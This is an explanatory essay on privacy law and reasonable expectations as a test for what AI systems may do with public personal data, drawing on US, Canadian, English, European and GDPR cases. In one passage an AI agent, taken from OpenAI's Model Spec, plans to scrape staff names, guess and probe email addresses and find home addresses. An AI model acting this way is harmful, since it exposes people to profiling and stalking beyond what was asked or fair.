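# Reasonable expectations as a guide to what AI systems may do with public information

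## What is reasonable-expectation reasoning, and where does it come from?

Reasonable-expectation reasoning is a way of deciding whether someone may use information about a person by asking what that person could fairly expect to happen to it. Courts developed it in cases about police surveillance and the press. European data protection law has a version for companies. Regulators and AI developers now apply this reasoning to AI systems that learn from, search and repeat public information. Public information here means information about a person that anyone can lawfully access, such as on an open web page, in a public register or in a news report.

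Suppose a user asks an AI system what a neighbour, Ruth Hallam, paid for her house and whether she has ever been in court. Hallam is an invented person, and in this example the user has never met her. A land register lists the sale price, and nine years ago a local newspaper reported that a court had fined her for driving without insurance. Anyone can legally find both facts. The system must answer or decline, and its developer has probably written no rule about neighbours, house prices and old fines.

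The system might already contain the facts. It runs on a language model, a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing, called its training data. If that data included the newspaper report, the model may be able to reproduce it, correctly or not. Developers gather much of their training data by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically and in bulk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes two kinds of scraping in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Targeted scraping follows criteria such as a language or a topic. In untargeted scraping, small programs follow every link they find, and the company may have little idea whose details it has copied.

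The system could also look for the information itself. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example of an agent doing this badly. A user wants contact details for everyone who works at a firm called Acme. The agent plans to scrape names from professional networking sites, guess email addresses, send test messages to see which ones bounce, and then find home addresses on the city's property map.

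### The argument and its mirror image

The case for answering the question about Hallam is that the price and the fine are public, and that someone who buys a house or appears in court could reasonably expect other people to look such things up. The system may therefore tell the user.

The argument depends mostly on its middle step, which people often skip. Boa (2009), in a study of four surveillance judgments of the Supreme Court of Canada, notes that courts often deny an expectation of privacy only because someone gathered the information in public. That treats the first step as proof of the second. The argument also has a premise, usually unstated, that a use a person could have expected does not wrong her.

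The same reasoning can also forbid a use, as two examples in the EDPB's draft show. In the first, a person uploads data to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. The EDPB concludes that this person can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data to develop AI models. In the second, the platform turns crawlers away with a robots.txt file, which lists the automated visitors a site does not want, and with CAPTCHA puzzles meant to admit only humans. It also prohibits anyone from using its users' data to develop AI. The EDPB concludes that this person cannot reasonably expect the scraping. Neither conclusion settles whether the scraping is lawful, because EU law treats expectations as one factor in weighing the company's interest against the person's.

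OpenAI's 2025 text also uses reasonable expectations as a ground for refusing to share information. Under it, a model should give out a public official's office telephone number but refuse to give out the personal one, "given the high expectation of privacy". The refusal holds even if the personal number is available online, so public availability alone is not enough to permit disclosure. An OpenAI privacy brochure describes the same practice for data about individuals generally.

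The argument for permitting a use and the argument for forbidding one rest on different principles, and a person can accept one without the other. The first rests on the principle that expected uses do no wrong, and the second on the principle that unexpected uses do wrong, which is much harder to defend. A minister who took a bribe did not expect a reporter to match his new house against a company register, but few people would say that his surprise gives him a complaint. Someone who finds Hallam's wallet on the pavement and asks how to return it is also using her details in a way she never foresaw, but she would presumably be glad of it.

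Whether a use is reasonably expected also depends heavily on how it is described. Hallam could expect "someone looking up the price" but might not expect "a machine joining the price, the fine and her employer into one paragraph for a curious stranger", though both phrases can describe the same event. The EDPB meets this difficulty when it acknowledges that people may know that others reuse what they post, but says they cannot always expect this for all purposes, all companies and all types of data. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, is one proposal for choosing the right description.

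### Two readings of "reasonable"

An expectation is reasonable in the descriptive sense if it matches what people believe will happen, and in the normative sense if people have a right to hold it, whatever happens in practice.

If the caretaker of a block of flats opens and reads the tenants' letters, and every tenant knows it, then on the descriptive reading no tenant has a reasonable expectation of unread post, because none of them believes that the post arrives unread. On the normative reading they all have that expectation, and the caretaker violates it. An expectation can also be reasonable on the descriptive reading but not on the normative one. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the US Supreme Court majority gave the example of a burglar in a summer cabin out of season. He has very good grounds to think that nobody will walk in, but the law does not recognise his expectation as legitimate.

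American judges have never settled on one reading of "reasonable expectation". The legal scholar Orin Kerr, in *The Government's Brief in United States v. Jones and the Four Models* (2011), identified four ways of deciding whether an expectation is reasonable. Under the probabilistic model, which is descriptive, a judge looks at how common or expected the conduct is. Under the policy model, which is normative, the judge considers which outcome is desirable. The other two models fall between these. Under the private facts model the judge considers the nature of the information, however someone obtained it, and under the positive law model the judge considers whether the conduct broke some other law.

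The four models can easily give different answers about Hallam. Neighbours look up house prices all the time, so the probabilistic model would allow an AI system to share the price. Many people consider an old conviction sensitive, which counts against disclosing it on the private facts model. The positive law answer depends on the country, and the policy answer depends on what one thinks would happen if every AI system told every neighbour.

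Canada's courts have more openly chosen a normative reading. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Tessling* (2004), police had flown over a man's house without a warrant and recorded its heat with a thermal camera. Justice Binnie wrote that expectation of privacy is "a normative rather than a descriptive standard". The Court of Appeal for Ontario later explained, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Reasonable expectation of privacy* (2012), that applying the standard is more a value judgment than a finding of fact. In *Protecting the Social Value of Privacy in the Context of Police Investigations*, Cockfield takes *Tessling* to imply that constitutional protection should not shrink merely because people surrounded by surveillance have come to expect less privacy. But the value judgment can also go against privacy. The police won *Tessling* because the court held that the heat pattern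 revealed too little about life inside the house to deserve protection.

### Whose expectation?

At least three parties have expectations about the Hallam request. Hallam is the person described (the "data subject" in data protection law). She may expect house buyers to consult the register and may have assumed that everyone forgot the fine years ago. The user expects an answer, perhaps because a search engine would have given one. The newspaper published its report for readers and may have objected to crawlers.

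These expectations can conflict, so it is a mistake to infer one from another. The user could reasonably expect an answer, but that doesn't show what Hallam could expect. The EDPB counts only the expectations of the person described, and the publisher's wishes matter through their effect on those expectations. For example, a site's technical barriers make scraping less expected if the people whose data it holds know about the barriers. Oddly, two people whose details appear on the same blocked page could then have different reasonable expectations if only one of them has read the site's policy. The normative reading avoids this problem more easily because it concerns what a person in that position has a right to expect.

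### A telephone booth in Los Angeles

The phrase became prominent through *Katz v. United States* (1967). Federal agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning gambling information to people in other states, so they attached a listening device to the outside of the public phone booth he used. A court convicted him based on the recordings. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government argued that the agents had not violated it, partly because they had never entered the booth.

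The Supreme Court sided with Katz. Justice Stewart's majority opinion, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Katz v. United States*, contains an early form of both arguments about public information. Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public" but may protect what he seeks to keep private, even in a place open to the public. Anyone could see Katz in the partly glass booth, but he had gone in to shut out "the uninvited ear", and he did not lose protection against being overheard just because he was visible.

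Justice Harlan agreed and, in a separate opinion, set out the two-part test that later courts adopted. The person must have shown an actual, subjective expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. A man at home normally meets both requirements, but people who talk in the open, within earshot of others, fail the second.

The first part, the subjective expectation, has mattered little. In *Do Subjective Expectations of Privacy Matter in Fourth Amendment Law?*, Kerr wrote that he could not think of a single case in which a court found no search because the defendant did not expect privacy, when expecting it would have been reasonable. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on what "society is prepared to recognise", and Harlan's wording could refer about equally well to the results of an opinion poll or to a moral judgment.

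Harlan himself took the normative side within four years. In *United States v. White* (1971), an informer had carried a hidden transmitter so that agents could listen to his conversations with a suspect. A plurality of the US Supreme Court saw no constitutional problem, reasoning that anyone who confides in another person risks betrayal. Harlan dissented. He argued that our expectations largely reflect existing law and custom, and that judges should not "merely recite the expectations and risks" without asking whether it is desirable to impose them on society. His point anticipates the objection that the test is circular because the practices being judged help form the expectations used to judge them. Harlan proposed that judges weigh a practice's effect on people's sense of security against its usefulness to law enforcement, an analysis that relied very little on expectations.

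People who borrow from *Katz* tend to overlook that its test determines when a constitutional safeguard applies. If a judge finds a reasonable expectation of privacy, the surveillance counts as a search, which the police may still carry out but usually only with a warrant. If the judge finds no such expectation, the Fourth Amendment ordinarily does not restrain the police, though statutes may. (People can also be protected on other grounds. Teaching American History's *Katz v. US* notes that the Supreme Court said in 2012 that *Katz* had added to the older rule against physical trespass without replacing it.) *Katz* therefore does not support a developer who concludes from "no reasonable expectation" that a use is acceptable.

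### Publishers, Strasbourg and the GDPR

Privacy law between private parties developed separately. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of the case law, describes two wrongs: intrusion, which means prying into someone's private affairs, and giving publicity to private facts. Both require that the conduct be "highly offensive to a reasonable person". For publicity, the matter must also be of no legitimate concern to the public. Typically a jury judges the conduct as an ordinary member of the community would, so a plaintiff's unusual sensitivity does not strengthen the claim. The test is offence rather than surprise, and a reasonable person might fully expect a tabloid to print something and still find it highly offensive.

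English law moved closer to the wording of *Katz* in *Campbell v MGN* (2004), a case about a newspaper that had photographed the model Naomi Campbell in the street outside a meeting of Narcotics Anonymous. The House of Lords held that a claimant must first show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. She must then persuade the judge that her privacy outweighs the newspaper's freedom of expression, and Campbell did both.

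The European Court of Human Rights uses the phrase more loosely when applying Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. The Council of Europe explains that governments may interfere with these only where the law specifically allows it and for a good reason such as public safety. In *Halford v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the court found that a senior police officer had a reasonable expectation of privacy in calls from her office telephone because nobody had warned her that the force might intercept them. Four years later, in *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom*, the judges called reasonable expectations a "significant, although not necessarily conclusive, factor".

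*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) shows how much that qualification can matter. An employer had banned personal use of its computers and then read an engineer's private messages. The court did not decide whether he still had a reasonable expectation of privacy despite the ban. It found a violation anyway, reasoning that Romania's courts had not protected him adequately and that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to nothing. Under Harlan's test, his claim would have failed without a reasonable expectation of privacy.

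Data protection law brought the idea to ordinary companies. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, lets an organisation process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override. Recital 47, rather than the article itself, mentions expectations. It calls for attention to people's reasonable expectations "based on their relationship with the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. ISW Legal's *Recital 47 Overriding Legitimate Interest* points out that recitals, which form part of the preamble, are not binding by themselves but guide the interpretation of the articles. Britain kept the wording in its own law after leaving the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 47 UK GDPR* reproduces it, with clients and employees as examples of a suitable relationship.

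Under *Katz*, a judge considers whether the person could count on not being overheard or observed, whereas a company applying Recital 47 considers whether the person could expect their data to be processed for this particular purpose, judged at the time and in the context of collection. The Recital 47 test fits public information better, because disputes over it seldom concern whether anyone may look. The company also makes the initial assessment itself, and a regulator or court may or may not review it later.

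The recital's examples suit a bank and its customers but fit scraping poorly, because Hallam has no relationship with a company that copies a newspaper's website. The EDPB acknowledges that there is often no direct relationship but still lists the relationship as a factor. It also holds that a company cannot establish a reasonable expectation merely by giving people the notices the GDPR requires, which suggests that the board does not read reasonable expectations as purely descriptive.

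### Why AI developers need such a test

No developer can write a rule for every combination of person, fact, questioner and purpose. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. One of the values in the revised document is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An obvious way to make such a standard more specific is to ask what the person being described could reasonably expect. This question makes the model consider someone who is not in the conversation, and it can apply to facts nobody thought of in advance. Companies that operate in Europe already have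 to consider it.

Applying the test to AI systems changes it, though. In the older settings, a judge, jury or regulator could decide what was reasonable, usually about one episode and with time to hear from the person affected. An AI system decides in seconds, and Hallam will probably never learn that anyone asked. The system also removes much of the effort a neighbour once needed to find a nine-year-old news report. Lawyers call the protection which that effort provided "practical obscurity".

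The older tests also had a further stage after the finding about expectations, which could be a warrant, a contest with press freedom, or a balancing of interests. A model that refuses simply because "she would not expect this", or answers simply because she would, skips that stage. OpenAI's 2025 text keeps a little of it in an example where a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's personal mobile number. The assistant declines, then invites the user to explain why they want to contact the mayor so that it can help through official channels.

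## Does making a fact public permit every use of it?

The argument for telling a user about Ruth Hallam's house price and old fine depended partly on what she could expect. Some lawyers and technology companies don't consider expectations. In their view a fact is either private or public, and anyone may collect a public fact, store it, combine it with others and repeat it. American courts come close to this position in several areas of law, and the position protects activities that most people value.

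### The argument that it does

In *Bad Bots*, Xiao (2021) traces a rule of "no privacy in public" through American law. People who sue someone for publicising what was already open to view usually lose. One woman sued the media company Viacom for photographing her as she kissed a man in a bathroom stall, but she lost her claim about private facts because she had kissed him in public before. The US Supreme Court has applied the same rule to police searches. It let officers look into a backyard from the air and go through rubbish bags on the pavement, reasoning that any member of the public could have done so.

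The rule is strongest for the press. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim against a television station that had named a rape victim, because its reporter had found the name in public court records. The Court ruled the same way in 1989 for a newspaper that had copied a victim's name from a police report, though it accepted that privacy might outweigh publication in other cases. Xiao recounts that a federal appeals court applied the rule to the web in 2019, when it doubted that people who make their LinkedIn profiles public keep any expectation of privacy in them.

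The third-party doctrine goes further, because it covers facts that were never public. Under this rule, a person who gives information to a company cannot reasonably expect the company to keep it from the government. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) traces the doctrine to two cases from the 1970s. One held that a bank customer had no protected interest in his cheques and deposit slips, because he took the risk that the bank would pass them on. The other held that a telephone subscriber had no protected interest in the numbers he dialled. If sharing information with a bank removes protection, publishing it on the internet would seem to remove it too. Recent rulings have narrowed the doctrine, but some courts still apply it broadly. Fallon, a lawyer writing on his firm's blog, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable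 expectation of privacy in unprotected records of their Google searches.

The free-speech argument rests on the interests of speakers and listeners. In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued that a right to control what others communicate about you is a right to have the government stop them from speaking. In his view, people may bind themselves by contract to keep a secret, but someone who promised nothing should be free to repeat what is true. He also worried that if a legislature may silence true speech because it upsets the person described, it could use the same reasoning against many other kinds of speech.

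In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court moved some way towards this view. Vermont had restricted the sale of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed and barred drug companies from using them in marketing. The court struck down the law because it found a strong case for treating such facts as speech and objected that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records. The justices suggested that a more consistent privacy law might have survived, so the case does not give companies a general right to trade in personal data.

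Much good work depends on the freedom to use public facts without asking the people they describe. A reporter can check a minister's new house against a company register without the minister's permission. Social scientists study what people write online. A firm can check whether a supplier's director has left earlier companies insolvent, and a woman about to meet a man from a dating site can look for reports of violence. The person described would often refuse permission, so requiring consent for every use would most benefit the people whom others have most reason to check.

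However, as with *Katz*, a ruling that the law gives no protection does not make a use acceptable. Volokh objects to governments silencing speakers, and a developer does not silence anyone when its AI system declines to mention Hallam's fine. But if a few companies came to answer most people's questions, their refusals might keep a fact from the public about as well as a ban would. The developer still has to decide which uses of public facts its system should help with.

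### Charles Medico's criminal record

In the late 1970s a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The journalists sued in 1979. After three of the men died, the FBI released their files, but it refused to release the file of the fourth, Charles Medico.

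The file was a rap sheet, a summary of one person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonment. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people. Courts and police stations around the country already held most of the entries as public records, so the journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in the summary. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with the FBI.

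Justice Stevens wrote that there was a "vast difference" between a computerised summary in one place and records that someone might find after "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations". The difficulty of that search gave Medico what the government's lawyers called practical obscurity. Stevens added that if the summaries were freely available, nobody would need the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to the public, to get one. Likewise, anyone who asks for a dossier, a compiled profile of one person, shows that its contents were hard to get. But people also want library catalogues and indexes of court judgments because the information is otherwise hard to find, and Stevens conceded that in many contexts difficulty of access is no reason to withhold information.

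He also denied that publication permanently ends a person's interest in privacy. In an earlier case, an Air Force academy had posted summaries of disciplinary hearings on 40 noticeboards, usually without names. The court still protected the cadets against later identification, partly because colleagues who once knew about a disciplinary case might have forgotten it. People who once knew about Hallam's nine-year-old fine may likewise have forgotten it.

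The Medico ruling was limited to the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court explained in a footnote that whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy was a different question. Reporters could still have published everything they found by visiting the courthouses themselves. But the ruling limited journalists' access to the file, because the justices treated the requester's purpose as irrelevant. A reporter investigating defence contracts had no better claim to it than a curious neighbour. Judge Starr, who had dissented in the lower court, would have considered how the record would be used and whom it described. He contrasted the record of an "inconspicuously anonymous next-door neighbor" with that of a high official.

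Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman applied the idea to the web in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013). They argued that online information is obscure to the extent that it lacks any of four things: visibility to search engines, access without a password or similar barrier, a link to an identifiable person, and enough clarity for a stranger to understand it. A report about "R. Hallam, 41" in an archive that search engines do not index lacks search visibility and a link to an identifiable person. On this account obscurity is a matter of degree, which fits ordinary behaviour better than a strict division into public and private. Xiao reports that Hartzog compares obscurity to a conversation in a crowded restaurant, where people talk because they don't expect other diners to listen, even though they could.

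### Aggregation

Aggregation, which means joining separate facts about a person, can cause trouble even when none of those facts is obscure (hard to find). In an influential account, *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), Daniel Solove wrote that joining data "can reveal new facts about a person that she did not expect" anyone to learn, a passage that Xiao quotes. Solove distinguished aggregation from secondary use, which means using data for a purpose unrelated to the one it was first collected for. The two often occur together. For example, researchers have analysed public tweets to identify users with mental health problems, a use that someone who joined Twitter to share cat videos probably did not expect.

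American judges took up the issue in the case of Antoine Jones, whom police in Washington suspected of running a cocaine ring. Police attached a GPS tracker to his Jeep without a valid warrant and recorded its movements around the clock for 28 days. The government relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and followed it for about 100 miles. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another.

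In *USA v. Lawrence Maynard* (2010), named after Jones's co-defendant, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, distinguished a month of a person's movements from a single trip. Judge Ginsburg gave two reasons. First, nobody had seen the whole month, and the chance that a stranger would do so was "essentially nil". He held that the test is what a reasonable person expects others might actually do, regardless of what they could lawfully do. This is a largely descriptive reading of reasonable expectation. Second, the month revealed things that no single trip did. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but one followed some weeks later by a visit to a baby supply shop "tells a different story". Someone who knows all of a person's journeys can work out whether he is a regular churchgoer, a heavy drinker or an unfaithful husband. Judges and scholars call this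 the mosaic theory, because small pieces together form a picture.

In 2012, a majority of the US Supreme Court decided Jones's case on the narrower ground that police had physically intruded on his vehicle. But five justices, in two separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Alito reasoned that people had never expected the police to record every movement of a car for weeks, because doing so had been too difficult and expensive. Justice Sotomayor thought even short-term monitoring could reveal a great deal about someone's political, religious and sexual life.

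In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority adopted much of this reasoning. Investigators had obtained at least seven days of records showing which masts a robbery suspect's mobile phone had connected to, averaging 101 location points a day. The court held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole" of his physical movements. Although the phone company held the records, the court refused to apply the third-party doctrine because hardly anyone can live a normal life without producing such records.

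### Can innocent steps add up to a wrong?

In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010), Chief Judge Sentelle stated the main objection to aggregation when his colleagues declined to reconsider the ruling: "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." He argued that Jones had no reasonable expectation of privacy on any single journey and so could not acquire one by making many. Sentelle added that movements do not become less public just because no one person sees them all.

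The arithmetic is sound only if each fact adds separately to what an observer learns, and facts about people often don't work like that. Suppose someone writes anonymously on a forum about living with bipolar disorder, and a reader knows that the writer lives in a town of 40,000 people. The posts mention working at the hospital (true of one resident in 50), having twins (one in 100) and growing up abroad (one in ten). Separately, these clues leave 800, 400 and 4,000 candidates. If the traits are unrelated, all three together fit about one person. The reader now knows a named neighbour's diagnosis, which no single clue would have revealed.

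The prosecutors in Jones's case relied on an inference of this kind. As the D.C. Circuit noted, they told the jury to look for the pattern in his journeys and presented that pattern as evidence of drug trafficking. The pattern would have been useless to them if it had revealed nothing beyond the separate trips. LinkedIn made a similar point in the 2019 case about its public profiles. A company called hiQ analysed the profiles to tell employers which workers competitors were most likely to recruit. The workers had published their job histories, but many would not want their employers to know that they might leave.

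The reply works against Sentelle's arithmetic because it shows that a conclusion can be private even when every premise is public. But it does not show that drawing the conclusion is wrong. The reporter investigating the minister also derives a new fact from public ones, and that is the value of her work. The reply also does not cover every dossier. Putting Hallam's house price and her fine side by side implies nothing further. If she has a complaint about that, it concerns lost obscurity or an inappropriate audience, and treating it as a complaint about inference is confusing.

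A more practical objection is that nobody can tell how much observation is too much. Sentelle asked when observation turns public driving into something private. Orin Kerr, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), urged judges to reject the mosaic theory. He argued that they had always evaluated each step of an investigation separately, and that the theory would force them to answer many new questions. *The Mosaic Theory’s Two Steps*, a survey of decisions after *Carpenter*, describes confusion in the lower courts about the theory's current place.

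*Chatrie* avoided part of this difficulty. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene, and had received two hours of Okello Chatrie's location records. The government argued that two hours was too little to count as a search. The Supreme Court disagreed and declined to set any minimum. Justice Kagan reasoned that limiting officials to a short extract offers little protection when they can choose it, with hindsight, from a database that covers everything. She also argued that the government's position had its own line-drawing problem, asking whether an officer who could take six hours of records without conducting a search could take six more after a short break. Justice Kavanaugh, who as an appeals judge in 2010 had shared Sentelle's concern about aggregation, joined her opinion. Justice Alito, who had supported protection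 against long-term tracking in Jones's case, dissented because he thought two hours far too short to reveal the whole of anyone's movements.

Kagan's approach focuses on how much someone is able to search rather than how much they collect, which is useful for thinking about AI systems that can search billions of pages for one paragraph about one person. But *Chatrie* is weak authority on public information, because Google's records covered people's movements inside homes and hospitals, and users treated the records as a personal diary. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for other reasons, asked why tracking a man digitally for an hour or two invades his privacy when an officer could lawfully follow him for just as long. The majority answered partly by pointing to the private places, but that answer doesn't apply to a dossier drawn entirely from open web pages.

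### A search on one name

The EU's Court of Justice dealt directly with open web pages in *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two official notices about an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security contributions. Years later, Google searches for his name still returned the notices, although he had long since settled the matter. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority. The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully on a ministry's orders, but upheld the one against Google.

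The Court of Justice agreed that Google had obligations of its own. It reasoned that a search on a person's name gives any internet user a structured overview of what the web contains about that person, which users could otherwise have pieced together only with great difficulty, if at all. The search engine therefore affects privacy in addition to any effect of the pages it links to. A person can ask it to remove results for searches on their name if the information has become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive for the purpose, even when the original page is lawful and stays online. This right usually outweighs the public's interest in finding the page through the name, unless there is a special reason for access, such as the person's role in public life.

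The ruling addressed both obscurity and aggregation through a remedy that applies to whoever brings the information together. *La Vanguardia* kept its archive, and a historian of Spanish property auctions could still find the notice by searching for other words, but a stranger who knew only the name would have more trouble. Critics object that the ruling leaves a private company to decide, usually without hearing from the publisher, what the public can easily find. A similar ruling would also face serious difficulty in the United States, because the government would be ordering a company to withhold true and lawfully published information.

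### Contextual integrity

Courts have found several reasons to restrict particular uses of public facts, but no general way to tell good uses from bad ones. Orrù, in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?*, gives two examples of the problem. Samaritans Radar, an app from a British charity, alerted Twitter users when someone they had chosen to monitor posted messages suggesting suicidal intent. The charity withdrew it within days because of widespread criticism. A similar service in New Zealand was reportedly widely accepted. Both relied on posts that people had made public, so public availability cannot explain the different reactions.

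One response is to require consent for each new use. Orrù discusses Thomas Ploug's proposal for a waivable legal right not to be profiled by AI from public data. She doubts that it would work, because people rarely know who is analysing their old posts, and an inference about one person may also expose relatives who never agreed. Other scholars distinguish the data a person published from the information someone can extract from it. EU law permits the use of even sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but some German lawyers argue that this does not cover conclusions the person could not reasonably expect to be sharing. Orrù favours combining this distinction with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity and rules on how organisations handle data.

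Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, set out the theory in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She begins by observing that people share information within social settings such as medicine, friendship and school, each with its own norms. A patient tells a doctor about their drinking, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. In her account, privacy means that information flows appropriately for its setting, which requires neither secrecy nor control of every flow by the person described.

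A description of an information flow must specify five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes from sender to recipient. Transmission principles include confidentiality, consent, sale, legal compulsion and an exchange in which both sides reveal something.

Suppose a primary school emails a newsletter to families and also posts it on its public website. One item congratulates Daniel Osei, aged nine, on winning a race at the Thursday swimming club. A man with no connection to the school later asks an AI agent for everything it can find about the Osei family, and the agent includes the item in a profile of Daniel.

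| Parameter | Newsletter | Profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The school | The AI agent |
| Recipient | Families and staff | A stranger |
| Subject | Daniel | Daniel |
| Information type | A sporting success | His age, his school and where he is on Thursdays |
| Transmission principle | Parents agreed, so that the school could celebrate its pupils | On request, without the parents' knowledge |

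Nissenbaum's recipients are the people whom the norms of the setting allow for, and technical access does not make the stranger in the second row one of them. Someone who believes that public facts are free for every use would object that the website was open, so the stranger could always have read it. But the school presumably left the page open so that families wouldn't have to remember a password.

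Her test for a breach compares the new flow with the established norms of the setting. If any parameter differs in a way those norms do not allow, the flow is a prima facie breach, meaning it is wrong unless someone can justify it. In Daniel's case, four of the five parameters have changed. The information type has changed even though the agent added no fact about the race, because someone reading the same words in a profile can learn where to find a child.

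Nissenbaum adds a second stage because the first alone would rule out every new practice. This stage evaluates whether the new flow of information is better than the old norm. It starts with who gains, who is harmed, and how the flow affects freedom, fairness and the balance of power between them. It then considers whether the flow serves the purposes and values of the setting better than existing practice does. If so, the old norm should give way. Established norms get the benefit of the doubt because they often reflect long experience.

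The profile fails at this stage. The stranger gains little that he is entitled to, and Daniel may be in danger. A school celebrates its pupils to encourage them and to build ties between families. If newsletter items routinely ended up in strangers' profiles, parents would withdraw consent and the school would stop printing names. Now suppose a researcher collects ten years of newsletters from 300 schools to count how often they praise girls and boys for sport, and publishes only the totals. She is also an outsider whom no parent had in mind, but her study would probably pass the second stage because it could help schools treat pupils more fairly and reveals nothing about Daniel.

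Contextual integrity also accounts for many of the uses that free-speech advocates want to protect. Governments open company registers partly so that outsiders can check who owns what, and a reporter who investigates a minister there is using the register for one of its purposes. The minister's surprise doesn't matter, because the register's norms already allow this use. This makes the theory more precise than a general appeal to expectations. In the terms used for reasonable expectations, the theory's first stage is largely descriptive, because it relies on norms that people actually follow, and its second is normative.

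The theory leaves a good deal to judgment, and the choice of setting can decide the result. Courts sit in public, and newspapers report on them, so that people can see how judges treat defendants. Telling a curious neighbour about Hallam's fine nine years later contributes almost nothing to that. But someone could choose neighbourhood life as the setting, where people have always passed on one another's old troubles, and find that only the sender has changed. Nissenbaum's method helps only a little in choosing between these descriptions. Its second stage can still separate some cases. If the neighbour is deciding whether to let Hallam drive his children to school, he has a better reason than curiosity to know about the fine.

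## Can scraping personal data for AI be justified by what people could expect?

A company that copies a newspaper's website to train a language model takes the report of Ruth Hallam's fine along with the football results. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the company would have a lot of freedom to decide which setting the report belongs to. EU data protection law is more prescriptive. The company needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR before it collects anything, and consent is rarely practical, because nobody can find and ask everyone named on several million pages. The company can't infer consent either. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB says that people don't agree to scraping for a specific purpose by posting something openly, and that the absence of a robots.txt file isn't consent. Private developers therefore often rely on legitimate interest.

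The board adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 for public consultation. It builds on the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish regulator had requested that opinion while Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was waiting to train a model on its users' posts.

### Three steps

Under Article 6(1)(f), the company must show that it is pursuing a legitimate interest, that it needs personal data to pursue it, and that the interests and rights of the people described do not override it. People's expectations matter only for the third requirement.

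The first step is easy to satisfy. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative, and the EDPB accepts that building a conversational assistant can qualify. If a developer has not yet decided what a general-purpose model is for, the draft only recommends that the developer describe the objective, for example as commercial or scientific.

At the second step, the company considers whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. It might collect from fewer sites, replace names with codes or use synthetic (artificially generated) data. The result depends mostly on what "equally well" means. No large model could pass if the developer had to show that it needed each individual page, but nearly every large model passes if a slightly worse model counts as a failure to achieve the purpose. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne took the more generous view in 2025.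 According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court accepted Meta's argument that alternatives such as anonymised data would lead to an inferior product.

The third step is the balancing test, in which the company weighs its interest against the effect on people. It considers how sensitive the data are, how much it collects, what may happen later and what people could reasonably expect. A model may memorise a passage and repeat it, and developers cannot easily remove personal data from a model after training. People who feel watched may also write less freely. If the effect on people outweighs the company's interest, it can add safeguards that the law does not already require, such as an opt-out list, and repeat the test.

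Other factors can therefore outweigh people's expectations, whether or not they expected their data to be used. The EDPB gives the example of an organisation that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no precautions against misuse. It concludes, without discussing what the speakers expected, that the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest.

### What makes scraping expected

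The type of site is one of several factors the draft lists as affecting what people can expect. Someone who releases a dataset for others to reuse has more reason to expect a crawler than someone who describes their debts on a support forum, even if both pages are public.

As a rule of thumb, the board also considers people more likely to expect reuse of information that they themselves made visible to everyone. Hallam published neither the house price nor the report of her fine, so this does not help a company that has scraped them. The draft suggests, as a possible safeguard, leaving out online registers in which anyone can look up a person's name and address, because the people listed may not realise how accessible their details are. But its advice on accuracy recommends government registries as reliable sources, so a developer deciding whether to scrape the land register can find support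 for either choice.

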